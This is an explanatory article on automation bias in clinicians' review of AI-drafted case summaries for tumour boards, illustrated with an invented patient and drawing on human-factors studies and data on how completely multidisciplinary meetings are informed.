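# Automation bias and AI-drafted case summaries in tumour boards and other multidisciplinary meetings

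## Case summaries in tumour boards and the arrival of AI drafts

A tumour board is a regular meeting of cancer specialists who discuss individual patients and recommend treatment. In Britain it is usually called the cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meeting. The patient does not attend, and some of the specialists may never have met the patient, so the meeting depends heavily on a case summary. A clinician prepares this short account of the patient's history, results and the question for the meeting beforehand, then shows it on a screen or reads it aloud.

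Hospitals have begun to use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, to draft case summaries from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file on the patient. A clinician reviews the AI draft before it goes to the meeting. Hospitals hope to save time this way, but a fact that matters to the treatment may drop out without anyone noticing. Clinicians also leave facts out of the summaries they write themselves, so a reviewed AI draft should be compared with a clinician's summary, not with a perfect one.

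### From referral to recommendation

According to *Analysing Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Patient Management*, the British meetings go back to the Calman–Hine report of 1995, which found that the delivery of cancer care varied, and they are now mandatory. A meeting cannot start until six professional groups are present: surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, histopathologists (who examine tissue under the microscope), cancer nurse specialists and a coordinator. The coordinator's job is administrative. The coordinator organises the meeting, makes sure the files are to hand and enters the outcome in each patient's record, according to *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer*.

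A case usually reaches the board at a turning point, such as a new diagnosis, a cancer that has progressed or a treatment that has to change. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (Yim, Damm and colleagues, 2026) describes how the doctor currently responsible for the patient summarises the history and presents the case to the specialists. This doctor is often a medical oncologist but sometimes a surgeon or radiation oncologist, and in many hospitals a medical assistant helps with the summary. After the specialists discuss the case, the same doctor takes the recommendation to the patient and may write it into the chart.

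Yim and colleagues report that preparation takes from five minutes to an hour or more per case, and a doctor with several cases can spend hours on it. For boards on chest cancers, Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA Architect*, report 15 to 30 minutes per clinician. A Microsoft team, Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, cite much longer averages from a study of one such board: 82 minutes for radiologists and 144 for pathologists. They do not say whether these averages are per case or per meeting, but per case is hard to believe.

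Estimates of how long the discussion itself lasts differ even more. Yim and colleagues surveyed 15 doctors in the United States and Britain. Nine reported 10 to 20 minutes per case, two reported less than 10, and four reported 20 or more. Yet according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted*, a Cancer Research UK review found that British teams often have less than two minutes per patient, and that gaps in critical information postpone 7% of cases. The survey sample is small and spans two health systems, and Yim and colleagues note that some specialties get through a case in five minutes, so both estimates may be right for different meetings. A two-minute discussion leaves little time to ask about anything missing from the summary.

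Other specialist meetings rely on summaries in much the same way, including heart teams choosing between surgery and a catheter procedure, committees deciding who joins a transplant waiting list, and psychiatric teams reviewing care plans. The drafting systems described below all come from cancer care.

### The parts of a case summary

Doctors format case summaries in different ways. Of the 15 doctors in Yim and colleagues' study, eight used a templated text document and three used slides; eight wrote brief bullet points and six wrote a concise paragraph. All 15 had seen practice differ between institutions. The researchers worked with oncologists from several hospitals to define a common structure with four parts. The description is a prose paragraph covering the patient's background, cancer stage and other illnesses, and sometimes the patient's preferences and the question for the board.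 The oncological history is a dated timeline of treatments, key tests and changes in health. Supporting data are excerpts from reports, laboratory values or images. The considered options are possible next steps with a brief reason for each, though not every presenter includes them.

An invented case shows the parts together.

> *Description.* Mrs Harlow, 71, a former smoker, has a new squamous cell cancer in the upper lobe of the right lung. It is stage IIIA, with a 4.4 cm tumour and spread to lymph nodes in the centre of the chest but none further away. She is active and runs her own household. She has chronic kidney disease. She looks after a husband with dementia and does not want a treatment that takes her to hospital every day for weeks. The question is whether to give drug treatment followed by surgery, or radiotherapy with chemotherapy. *Oncological history.* A CT scan for a persistent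 cough showed the tumour on 20 January 2026. On 3 February, PET-CT showed activity only in the tumour and the central lymph nodes. Biopsies of both confirmed squamous cell cancer on 12 February, and a brain MRI was clear on 19 February. She has had no treatment so far. *Supporting data.* The summary includes excerpts from the scan and pathology reports. Her lung function is good enough for surgery. Her kidney filtration rate (eGFR) was 41, where 90 or more is normal, when the kidney clinic measured it on 9 January 2025. It has not been measured since. *Considered options.* The options are (a) chemotherapy with immunotherapy, then removal of the lobe, or (b) six weeks of daily radiotherapy with chemotherapy, then immunotherapy.

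Cisplatin, a standard chemotherapy drug for lung cancer, can damage the kidneys. Most oncologists would avoid it in a patient with an eGFR of 41 and consider carboplatin, whose dose they calculate from kidney function. Mrs Harlow's wish is a strong reason against option (b).

Neither fact is in an obvious place in her record. The eGFR is in a letter from the kidney clinic that is 14 months old when the board meets in March 2026. Her wish is in a specialist nurse's note of a telephone call. A lung clinic note from January 2026 contains the line "kidney function normal", which somebody copied forward from 2021.

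### How a language model drafts the summary

The simplest method is to give the model a stack of notes and one prompt, as Yim and colleagues did in most of their experiments. Blondeel and colleagues built a more elaborate system, the Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, in which several LLM-based programs, or agents, each handle part of the work. Their patient history agent uses prompt templates to extract the tumour's site, type, stage, biomarkers and treatments, then writes a timeline with citations to the record. The Oxford team runs its own summarising agent on Microsoft's orchestrator and has approval to test it, first on anonymous cases and then in simulated meetings. Whatever the design, the software has to choose what to read, find the facts, reconcile them and write them up, and the information about Mrs Harlow's kidneys can be lost at any of these steps.

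#### Choosing the notes

Patient records are long, so developers use only part of them. The median record covered 8.5 years and 3,255 clinical events among the 1,180 patients whose records Kiiskinen and colleagues processed at Stanford. Yim and colleagues kept the 30 most recent notes for two of their datasets, and judged that limit sufficient for one of the two after studying notes already filtered for relevance. For chest cancer cases from Stanford, they took notes from a 180-day window, which would exclude Mrs Harlow's kidney letter however important its contents.

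Filtering notes by type has a similar effect. At University Hospital Essen, Yim and colleagues left out inpatient nursing notes, and a somewhat broader rule would remove the telephone note with Mrs Harlow's wish. For cases from the University of Washington, where the task was to predict the board's recommendation, they kept mainly notes from cancer specialists, surgeons, radiologists and pathologists, a list that does not include kidney specialists. They also capped the text at 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), dropping the oldest notes first.

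Some documents never reach the software. Kiiskinen and colleagues warn that their data export may lack outside hospitals' records and external laboratory results that clinicians consult in practice.

Selecting which records the model receives appears to harm the summaries. In the study by Yim and colleagues, oncologists rated the AI summaries fairly well overall, but the low completeness scores traced back to files that length limits had excluded from the input. The study used models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may accept more text, which would ease the token limit, but a date window or specialty filter would still exclude records unless somebody changed the rule.

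#### Extracting and merging the facts

VISTA Architect, the system that Kiiskinen and colleagues built, illustrates the next steps well because they published its instructions. The software splits the record into segments, and a model turns each segment into a list of events. Every event gets a date, a type, a description of at most 80 characters and a reference to its source. Such references make source links possible: a reader can click from a statement in the summary to the passage it came from. (A missing fact, of course, has no link.)

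The model is instructed to keep laboratory values only if they are abnormal or inform a decision, so an eGFR of 41 should be included. It is also instructed to include "goals of care", but it is unclear whether a model would put Mrs Harlow's reluctance to travel under that heading.

The system then merges repeated entries, so that a condition mentioned 50 times in the notes becomes one event. Without this step the timeline would be unreadable, but when entries conflict, the system has to drop one. In Mrs Harlow's record the newer statement about her kidneys is wrong, so a rule that prefers recent entries would keep "kidney function normal" and discard the measurement. Kiiskinen and colleagues give their own invented example of a failure, in which the system reports a CT scan from August as the latest and misses one from November that an outside hospital had uploaded. It also lists the patient's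 lung disease and high blood pressure but omits an underactive thyroid.

#### Writing to length

The last step is compression, which is severe whoever writes the summary. In Yim and colleagues' skin cancer cases from Essen, each patient's notes averaged around 25,000 words. The description, history and supporting data in the hospital's own board reports totalled about 450 words.

Stanford's format for chest cancer is tighter still. Kiiskinen and colleagues' prompt asks for exactly four lines and 750 to 999 characters: the patient and the cancer, the prior therapy, the question for the board and the board's decision. There is no line for other illnesses and none for the patient's wishes. Before the meeting, when the fourth line is still empty, Mrs Harlow's case might come out like this (shortened here to less than half the target length by leaving out detail on the scans and biopsies):

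> Harlow is a 71-year-old woman with stage IIIA (T2b N2 M0) squamous cell carcinoma of the right upper lobe. Biopsies confirmed cancer in the lung and central lymph nodes, and PET-CT and brain MRI showed no distant spread. She has had no prior therapy. The question for the tumor board is whether to give chemo-immunotherapy followed by lobectomy, or chemoradiation followed by immunotherapy.

Every statement in the summary is true, and the gaps don't come only from the model. Stanford's board was already using this format, and a hurried doctor filling it in could easily produce the same text. But the format does allow the first line to mention kidney disease. VISTA Architect also shows other conditions and allergies on a separate screen, which helps anyone who opens it.

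### Who reads the draft, and what they can check

The clinician who reviews the draft can check it against the EHR. How well this works depends partly on whether the reviewer knows the patient. An oncologist who has seen Mrs Harlow in clinic may immediately remember her kidney problem. Blondeel and colleagues also expect assistants "with partial context" to produce summaries with their system, and an assistant who has never met her would have to find the letter.

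Kiiskinen and colleagues needed a clinician to spend roughly 40 to 60 minutes per patient reading the chart to establish the correct answers for their evaluation. That is a stricter exercise than a review before a meeting, but it takes about twice the 15 to 30 minutes they give for preparing a case by hand. A reviewer who checked everything in an AI draft would save no time, so in practice review has to be selective.

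The presenter may be the reviewer or a colleague. A presenter who knows the patient can supply a missing fact aloud. This is one good reason for the advice in *The Interdisciplinary Management of Lung Cancer in the European Community* that at least one member who knows the case should be present. The other specialists may have only the summary, and a surgeon who reads the three lines above has no particular reason to ask about kidney function.

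Tumour board members can check parts of a summary against the original evidence. Ellis-Caleo, Keyes and colleagues put AI summaries on the screen at Stanford's live meetings. Their paper, *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board*, describes tumour boards as reviewing the original scans and pathology during the discussion. A systematic review, *Factors influencing the quality and functioning of oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, recommends routinely projecting the images. If a draft gave the wrong size for Mrs Harlow's tumour, the radiologist could correct it from the scan. But a chest scan would not help anyone notice that the draft had left out her eGFR of 41 or her husband's dementia.

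Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. Research on it uses "error of omission" to mean a person's failure to act or check because the system gave no prompt. "Missed action" is a clearer name for this, and it leaves "omission" free to mean a relevant fact that is in the record but not in the summary. For example, leaving Mrs Harlow's kidney disease out of the draft is an omission, and if the reviewer never looks for the clinic letter because the draft doesn't mention her kidneys, that is a missed action. A commission error is following wrong output although better information was available, as when the draft repeats "kidney function normal" and the oncologist proposes cisplatin with the letter still in the file.

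An omission from an AI draft need not lead to a missed action, since a reviewer who knows the patient may restore the fact in seconds. A fact that is still missing after review does not alone prove automation bias. The reviewer may have checked carefully but run out of time, or may have searched a record that never included the outside hospital's letter containing the fact.

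## Why a missing fact is hard to notice in a fluent summary

Psychologists developed the theory of automation bias in the 1990s using flight simulations. A computer monitored the instruments and announced whatever needed attention, and the researchers counted how often people missed something it had not announced. A clinician reviewing an AI draft has a similar but harder job, because the simulations showed the instruments and the announcements on the same screen, whereas the clinician has to leave the draft and open the patient's record.

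### The flight experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short trials, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that told them when a gauge had gone into the red or the aircraft had passed a waypoint, and what to do about it. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

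Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six leaves 59%.) Commission errors were even more common. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six, although the correct readings were in front of them.

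Over all 100 events, Skitka's aided students gave more correct responses than unaided students (88.67 against 83.68). They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other 12. The statement in the 1999 abstract that unaided participants outperformed those with a very but not perfectly reliable aid therefore holds only for the events on which the aid failed. An imperfect aid can improve the total and still make one kind of failure many times more common, so the net effect depends on how often the aid fails.

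These were students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit, and nobody should expect oncologists to miss 41% of anything on this evidence. The basic pattern isn't confined to students, though. Earlier work by Mosier and colleagues had found both kinds of error among pilots in simulated flight, according to Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*

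### Why people stop looking

Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to examine. They describe several ways in which a missing mark can lead a radiologist to fail to act. The radiologist may search less of the image, or may see a borderline feature that would have justified recalling the woman for tests but dismiss it because the software has not marked it. Some users may even reverse a decision to recall after seeing no mark, although the software's instructions forbade this.

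A reviewer of Mrs Harlow's draft might cut the search short by never opening the letter from the kidney clinic. Another might half remember a kidney problem and conclude that it can't have been serious, since the draft leaves it out. The second error is more worrying because knowing the patient is the best protection against an omission, and here it fails. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, a report on clinical decision-making in the NHS, warns that staff may similarly come to treat the lack of an AI flag as a sign of low risk, particularly under pressure.

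*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. The size of the drop means little, because there were only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately packed the test set with errors. But the experiment resembles a missing fact in a summary more closely than most experiments on automation bias do, because the readers went wrong where the software had marked nothing.

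#### Workload

This behaviour is usually called complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explains it in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A doctor who prepares six cases between clinics fits this description well. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. The review treats it together with automation bias because both depend on where people direct their attention.

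Workload can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found that people prescribing with imperfect computer alerts missed actions and made commission errors, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made any difference. The interruptions may have been too mild, or prescribing may have been the only real task, with nothing competing with it continuously as the joystick did in the flight experiments. Either way, a quiet hour for review may not be enough to remove the problem.

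#### The cost of checking

Some researchers object to the word "complacency" because it blames the user. Alberdi and colleagues cite an alternative account by Wickens and Dixon, in which people know the aid is unreliable but choose to depend on it to save effort for other work. On this view, relying on the draft is a trade-off, and whether it is a bad one depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm a mistake would do.

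*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* reports an experiment in which participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with the help of a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. They could verify its advice with a calculator, but doing so cost them money. When more was at stake, they verified more often and were more likely to reject bad advice, which is encouraging for tumour boards, where the stakes are high. But participants verified a more transparent version of the aid less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. If AI drafts work the same way, a design that makes the draft easier to trust could reduce checking without improving the reviewed summary.

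Checking a summary for missing facts means reading the whole chart, which takes a lot of time. A reviewer who does this for several patients in a row and finds nothing missing will probably stop checking.

#### Past reliability

The flight experiment suggests that people's reliance on an aid depends only loosely on how well they think it works. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it put the figure at 81% on average, and they still missed two-fifths of the events it failed to announce. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to miss more (the correlation was 0.44). In mammography, too, Alberdi and colleagues found that automation bias could coexist with users' stated mistrust of the software. A clinician who sincerely distrusts AI summaries may therefore still not open the record to check one.

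### Finding an omission and finding a false statement

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether warnings helped. The participants were 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Those taught about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training. But the lesson had no effect on missed actions. Adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid reduced neither kind of error. This is unsurprising for missed actions, because when the aid fails to announce an event, there is no message to add the word to.

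The same asymmetry applies to reviewing text. A reviewer can test a statement that appears in a draft. If the draft said that Mrs Harlow's cancer had spread to her liver, her oncologist would probably stop at once because it contradicts what they know. A reviewer who doesn't know her could still check the record for a supporting scan. When the draft leaves out her eGFR of 41, the reviewer has no statement to test, and must think of kidney function unprompted or read the record again.

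Finding omissions also takes more work than checking what a draft says. A draft with 15 statements needs 15 checks, and source links make each one quick. To establish that nothing is missing, somebody has to go through the record itself, which may hold thousands of entries. When scoring drafts, a reviewer can estimate precision by checking the draft's statements, but has to start from the record to estimate recall.

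Checking what a draft says also leaves less time to search the record for what it omits. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a more sensitive warning tool usually produces more false alarms, which take users time to deal with and may keep them from finishing their own search. A reviewer can miss the kidney letter without being complacent, by carefully following all 15 links in a draft and then running out of time.

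Reviewers do not reliably catch false statements, because many are plausible and conflict with nothing else. "Kidney function normal" is what a reader would expect of most patients, and a source link would lead to a real clinic note containing exactly those words. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a disorder of heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs. Sánchez also describes a mammography experiment and a trial with 44 physicians in which wrong AI advice misled doctors. With a false statement, though, a reviewer at least has a place to start looking.

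Some omissions are also harder to notice than others. An oncologist who is about to propose cisplatin will normally want a recent kidney result, and may notice that there is none. Sometimes the draft itself contains a clue, such as a drug with no illness to explain it. But reviewers don't routinely look for a preference like Mrs Harlow's wish to avoid daily hospital visits, and nothing else in the draft implies it, so a reviewer who hasn't spoken to her or read the nurse's note has almost no chance of noticing that it is missing.

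Writing a summary by hand gives some protection against omissions, because the doctor has to open the record and may come across the kidney letter while looking for a scan date. A doctor who starts with a finished draft does not have to open the record to produce a summary.

### The fluency hypothesis

AI drafts also differ from the cockpit aid in being well written. According to the fluency hypothesis, readers take smooth text as a sign that the content is sound and complete, so they search less carefully for gaps.

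The hypothesis has some support in general psychology. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information "processing fluency". In laboratory experiments, people tend to judge a statement more likely to be true when it is easy to read or already familiar. Those experiments deal with judgements of truth, usually about single sentences, so it takes a further inference to apply them to judgements about whether a whole summary contains everything important.

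It is reasonable to infer that a polished summary is complete, because a tired junior doctor's unfinished work often looks unfinished. Half-finished bullet points and a "?renal" in the margin can show a reader roughly where information is missing. A language model's prose is usually just as smooth when the model never received half the record. The four-line draft on Mrs Harlow would read the same whether the software had received the kidney letter and omitted it or had never received it. A missing fact is also harder to notice in a paragraph than on a paper form, where an empty box labelled "kidney function" would be conspicuous.

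Sánchez calls it plausible that generative models make automation bias more likely, because confident, fluent language can convey more certainty than the output deserves, but notes that none of the studies the review identified had tested this directly. A single author selected the studies, and the review included only those involving AI systems that produced a diagnostic output, so it could have excluded an experiment on the fluency of case summaries.

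According to the same review, physicians given identical incorrect advice lost a similar amount of diagnostic accuracy whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. This counts against placing too much of the blame on AI. If the finding also holds for summaries, a polished account from a senior colleague could make readers as inattentive as an AI draft would. However, the colleague will usually have met the patient or at least read the notes.

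Researchers could easily design a fair test of whether fluency hides a missing fact. They could remove one decisive fact from a case, give the remaining facts to some reviewers as polished prose and to others as rough notes, and count how many in each group supplied the missing fact. If the two groups did equally well, fluency would not be the problem, and hospitals could concentrate on workload and the effort of checking.

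### How much a reviewer has to restore

Even if reviewers miss many omissions, the reviewed draft could still be better than what a clinician would have written. A little arithmetic shows when. Call a fact decisive if it could change the board's recommendation, as Mrs Harlow's eGFR could. Let *a* be the share of decisive facts missing from the AI draft, *d* the share of those missing facts that the reviewer restores, and *h* the share missing from a summary that the clinician writes unaided. After review, the share still missing is *a*(1 − *d*). AI drafting gives the board more complete information only if

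*a*(1 − *d*) < *h*, which is the same as *d* > 1 − *h*/*a*.

In this example, a meeting's cases contain 20 decisive facts in total, with *a* = 0.16 and *h* = 0.10. These and all other numbers in the table are invented.

| How the summaries are made | Decisive facts missing, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Clinician writes them unaided (*h* = 0.10) | 2.0 |
| AI draft, no review (*a* = 0.16) | 3.2 |
| AI draft, reviewer restores a quarter (*d* = 0.25) | 2.4 |
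| AI draft, reviewer restores three-eighths (*d* = 0.375) | 2.0 |
| AI draft, reviewer restores half (*d* = 0.5) | 1.6 |

The break-even point is *d* = 0.375. A reviewer who restores a quarter of the missing facts improves the draft and may well feel that the review was worthwhile, but the clinician's own summary would have served the board better.

Better models will lower *a*, but *d* may fall at the same time, for two reasons. Reviewers who seldom find anything missing have less reason to search, as the work on past reliability and the effort of checking would suggest. The omissions that remain in a better draft are also likely to be obscure, since developers will have fixed the obvious ones first. If *a* falls to 0.12 and *d* to 0.10, the reviewed draft lacks 2.16 facts out of 20, slightly more than the clinician's 2.0 and well above the 1.6 that careful reviewers achieved with the worse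 draft. A better draft can therefore lead to a less complete summary while *a* is still above *h*. Once *a* is below *h*, the AI draft is more complete than the clinician's even if nobody reviews it.

The formula counts all decisive facts equally, leaves out false statements, and assumes that the reviewer never deletes a decisive fact to save space. It also treats *a*, *d* and *h* as fixed, although each will vary from case to case. If the facts the software misses are mostly buried in old letters, *d* will be low, but a clinician working alone would probably have missed many of those letters too, so *h* will be high for those cases. A hospital that measured *h* on simple cases and *a* on complicated ones would get the wrong answer.

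On the other hand, a draft can remind clinicians of facts they would have forgotten. An oncologist writing from memory about a patient they have treated for eight years may forget an operation from the second year, but software that has read the whole record may include it. Experiments on automation bias support this. Skitka's aided students did better overall, and Lyell and colleagues found that correct alerts sharply reduced prescribing errors. In the formula, this benefit appears as a low *a*.

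A draft can also save time that the clinician can spend reading the record. If a draft cuts the preparation of a case from 25 minutes to ten, the clinician could use the 15 minutes saved to read quite a few old letters, and *d* could rise well above the break-even point. But clinicians may not use the time this way. In the flight experiment, the aid took over much of the monitoring, yet the students who had it were no better at the joystick task and found the work just as difficult. A doctor with five more cases to prepare may also reasonably spend the 15 minutes on the next one.

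## How specialist meetings handle incomplete case information

If the clinician reviewing Mrs Harlow's draft misses the kidney letter, it seems reasonable to expect one of the several specialists at the meeting to ask about her kidneys. But specialists who work from the same summary may all miss what it leaves out. Studies of meetings without AI can help to test both expectations and give a rough idea of how complete case information was before AI drafts were introduced.

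### What observers hear in the meeting

Many observers use a rating sheet called MDT-MODe (Metric for the Observation of Decision-Making), which Lamb and colleagues developed for cancer meetings. For each patient, the observer rates six kinds of information from 1 to 5: history, scans, pathology, other illnesses, psychological and social circumstances, and the patient's views on treatment. The observer also rates each profession's contribution and notes whether the team reached a decision.

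*Multi-disciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in Norway and Denmark* (Gouliaev, Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes a scale that scores first-hand knowledge of the patient above second-hand knowledge. A 5 for the patient's other illnesses, circumstances or views requires comprehensive first-hand knowledge, while comprehensive second-hand knowledge earns a 3. A surgeon who read out the nurse's entire note about Mrs Harlow's wishes would therefore get a 3, and the nurse who took the call could get a 5.

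The table gives mean scores from three studies. The breast cancer figures come from *Analysing Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Patient Management*, which covered 346 cases at ten meetings of one London team. The lung cancer figures come from Gouliaev, who rated 69 cases at six meetings. The Swiss figures, from *Team functioning across different tumour types*, cover the 125 cases in which the observers agreed the board had made a decision.

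| Information | Breast, London | Lung, Denmark | Lung, Norway | Several cancers, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3.91 | 4.96 | 4.95 | 4.8 |
| Scans | 3.62 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Pathology | 4.42 | 3.98 | 4.09 | 2.4 |
| Other illnesses | 1.36 | 3.26 | 4.32 | 2.1 |
| Psychological and social circumstances | 1.69 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.6 |
| Patient's views | 1.47 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.6 |

Scores for patients' views are close to the bottom of the scale everywhere. A simpler study, *Medical and Nonmedical Information during Multidisciplinary Team Meetings in Cancer Care*, counted how often topics came up in 336 discussions of brain tumours, sarcomas and liver or bile duct cancers. Participants mentioned the patient's other illnesses in 48.5% of cases and the patient's preferences in 4.2%.

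Lung meetings pay much more attention to patients' other illnesses than breast meetings do. Gouliaev and colleagues point out that lung function and heart disease help decide whether a lung cancer patient can have curative treatment, so a lung board has a strong reason to ask about them. Mrs Harlow's board would probably discuss her lungs and might discuss her kidneys, but on these figures it probably would not discuss her wish to avoid daily hospital visits.

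A team can score low without leaving anything out. The London researchers found silence hard to interpret because a team may not mention other illnesses when the patient has none, and most of their breast cancer patients were probably in good general health. Patients may also have no views to report yet. Gouliaev and colleagues explain that fast diagnostic pathways often bring a case to the board before anyone has told the patient that they have lung cancer. MDT-MODe rates what people say without comparing it with the record, so its scores cannot be used to estimate *h*, the share of decisive facts missing from clinicians' own summaries, for the break-even calculation.

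The people most likely to know a patient's wishes also say very little. In the London meetings, breast care nurses scored 1.79 for their contribution and surgeons scored 4.65. Specialist nurses attended three of the six lung meetings and took no part in discussing the cases. *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, a systematic review by Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026), describes an analysis by Soukup and colleagues in which surgeons did 47% of the talking, while nurse specialists and coordinators did between 1% and 4%. The nurse who spoke to Mrs Harlow on the telephone might attend the meeting and never mention the call.

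#### When teams notice that something is missing

Teams do postpone cases when they lack information. The lung teams postponed 14 of their 69 cases until they had further tests. Schweiger and colleagues cite another study in which more than a third of cases had to be discussed again because information was incomplete. But a missing biopsy result is easy to notice, because everyone expects one and a pathologist is usually there to present it. Missing information about the patient's kidney function is easier to overlook because nobody has the job of presenting it.

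The team in the London study apparently did not see never having met a patient as a reason to postpone a recommendation. No team member had met 72 of the 346 patients before the meeting. The team made a recommendation for 68 of those 72 (94%), compared with 244 of the 266 patients (92%) whom at least one member had met. The patients nobody had met may have had simpler cases, and the study did not assess whether the recommendations were good.

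*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of Oncoguide, a program that follows treatment guidelines as a decision tree. Researchers could not assess some cases with it because the information available at the meeting was incomplete. Missing information that a meeting might not notice stops such a program at the branch that requires it.

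A high decision rate is weak evidence that a board had the information it needed. Soukup, Petrides and colleagues (2016), in *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*, analysed 1,045 case discussions by four London teams. Better information generally made a decision more likely, but according to Schweiger and colleagues, information about other illnesses slowed the teams down. Patients with other illnesses probably had more complicated cases. A board that has not heard about Mrs Harlow's eGFR of 41 has one less thing to discuss and so may decide faster.

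### Why some recommendations fail after the meeting

A missing fact may come to light when the patient's doctor tries to act on the meeting's recommendation. To trace the effects of incomplete information, Blazeby, Donovan and colleagues in Bristol recorded consecutive treatment decisions for cancers of the oesophagus, stomach and pancreas, then checked hospital records to see what happened (*Analysis of clinical decision-making in multi-disciplinary cancer teams*, 2006). Doctors did not carry out 41 of the 273 decisions, most often because of another illness, followed by the patient's own choice.

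*Waiting times for cancer treatment* (Goolam-Hossen, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2011), a second study from the same group, followed 363 recommendations and defined the reasons more precisely. "Another illness" meant a condition the patient already had but the team did not know about when it discussed the case. Illnesses that developed later were counted separately. *Translation of oncology multidisciplinary team meeting (MDM) recommendations into clinical practice* (Vinod, Wellege and colleagues, 2021), an Australian study and the largest of the three compared below, checked the treatment of 771 patients from nine kinds of cancer meeting at one hospital.

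| Study | Cases | Doctors did not follow the board | Reason: another illness | Reason: patient's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blazeby and colleagues | 273 | 41 (15%) | 18 | 14 |
| Goolam-Hossen and colleagues | 363 | 71 (20%) | 32 | 13 |
| Vinod and colleagues | 771 | 60 (8%) | 1 | 17 |

In the second Bristol study, about one recommendation in eleven was overturned because the patient had an existing illness the team had not known about. Most changes were towards gentler treatment. In 21 of the 32 cases, the board had recommended palliative chemotherapy or radiotherapy, but the patient received supportive care or a stent (a tube that keeps a blocked passage open) instead. The boards had evidently thought these patients were fitter than they were.

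Revising the plan may also have delayed treatment. Patients whose doctors followed the recommendation started treatment after a median of 24 days, compared with 35 days for those who switched to another active treatment. Goolam-Hossen and colleagues caution that complicated cases may take longer and have their plans changed more often, so the missing information may not have caused the whole delay.

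These studies are the most direct evidence that gaps in a meeting's information affect treatment, but their rates are hard to interpret because they leave out every case in which nobody noticed the problem. If Mrs Harlow's board recommended cisplatin and her oncologist gave it, the study would count the recommendation as successfully carried out. Goolam-Hossen and colleagues say they did not record how many of the recommendations that doctors followed were based on incomplete information, so the true number affected could be considerably higher than 32.

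However, some of the 32 cases may not involve an omission from a summary. The researchers established that the team did not know about the illness, but not whether the patient's record mentioned it before the meeting. A patient's refusal is even harder to classify. Mrs Harlow had already told a nurse what she wanted, but another patient might accept chemotherapy in principle and change their mind after an oncologist explains the side effects.

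#### Why the Australian result is so different

Vinod and colleagues call it surprising that other illnesses had little effect in their data. The boards may already have taken these illnesses into account. Poor documentation could also be responsible, because in 12 of the 60 cases the researchers could not find out why the doctors had departed from the recommendation, and in another ten the notes did not show whether anyone had carried it out. The study also covered all kinds of recommendation, including follow-up without treatment, and counted the 99 patients who had received only part of the recommended care separately from the 60.

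Their lung meeting had the highest failure rate, at 22 of 142 patients (15%), even though its staff filled in a form beforehand with each patient's other illnesses, general fitness and lung function. The form may still have helped, since lung patients were the oldest group and had the most other illnesses, and the failure rate might have been higher without it. Patients discussed at more than one meeting were more likely to get what the board recommended (odds ratio 2.9, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 7.2), possibly because the team had learned more about them in between.

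#### Newer studies

Across the studies that Schweiger and colleagues reviewed, doctors carried out between 64% and 96% of recommendations. In the most recent studies, from 2025, patient preference was the most common reason for not following a recommendation. One of these, *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations in Patients with Multiple Myeloma*, covered 290 board cases from 2023 and found high adherence overall, with patient preference a frequent reason for the exceptions. *Impact of multidisciplinary tumor meetings on clinical outcomes, treatment concordance*, a review of breast cancer meetings, found 17 studies in which adherence ranged from 17% to 93%. Researchers again cited patient preference most often as the reason for non-adherence, followed by other illnesses.

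The pattern also appears outside cancer care. In *Multidisciplinary team meetings for patients with complex extremity defects*, a study of people with severe limb damage, 21.6% of the meeting's decisions were not carried out, most often because the patient found them unacceptable. Recommendations to amputate were especially likely not to be followed.

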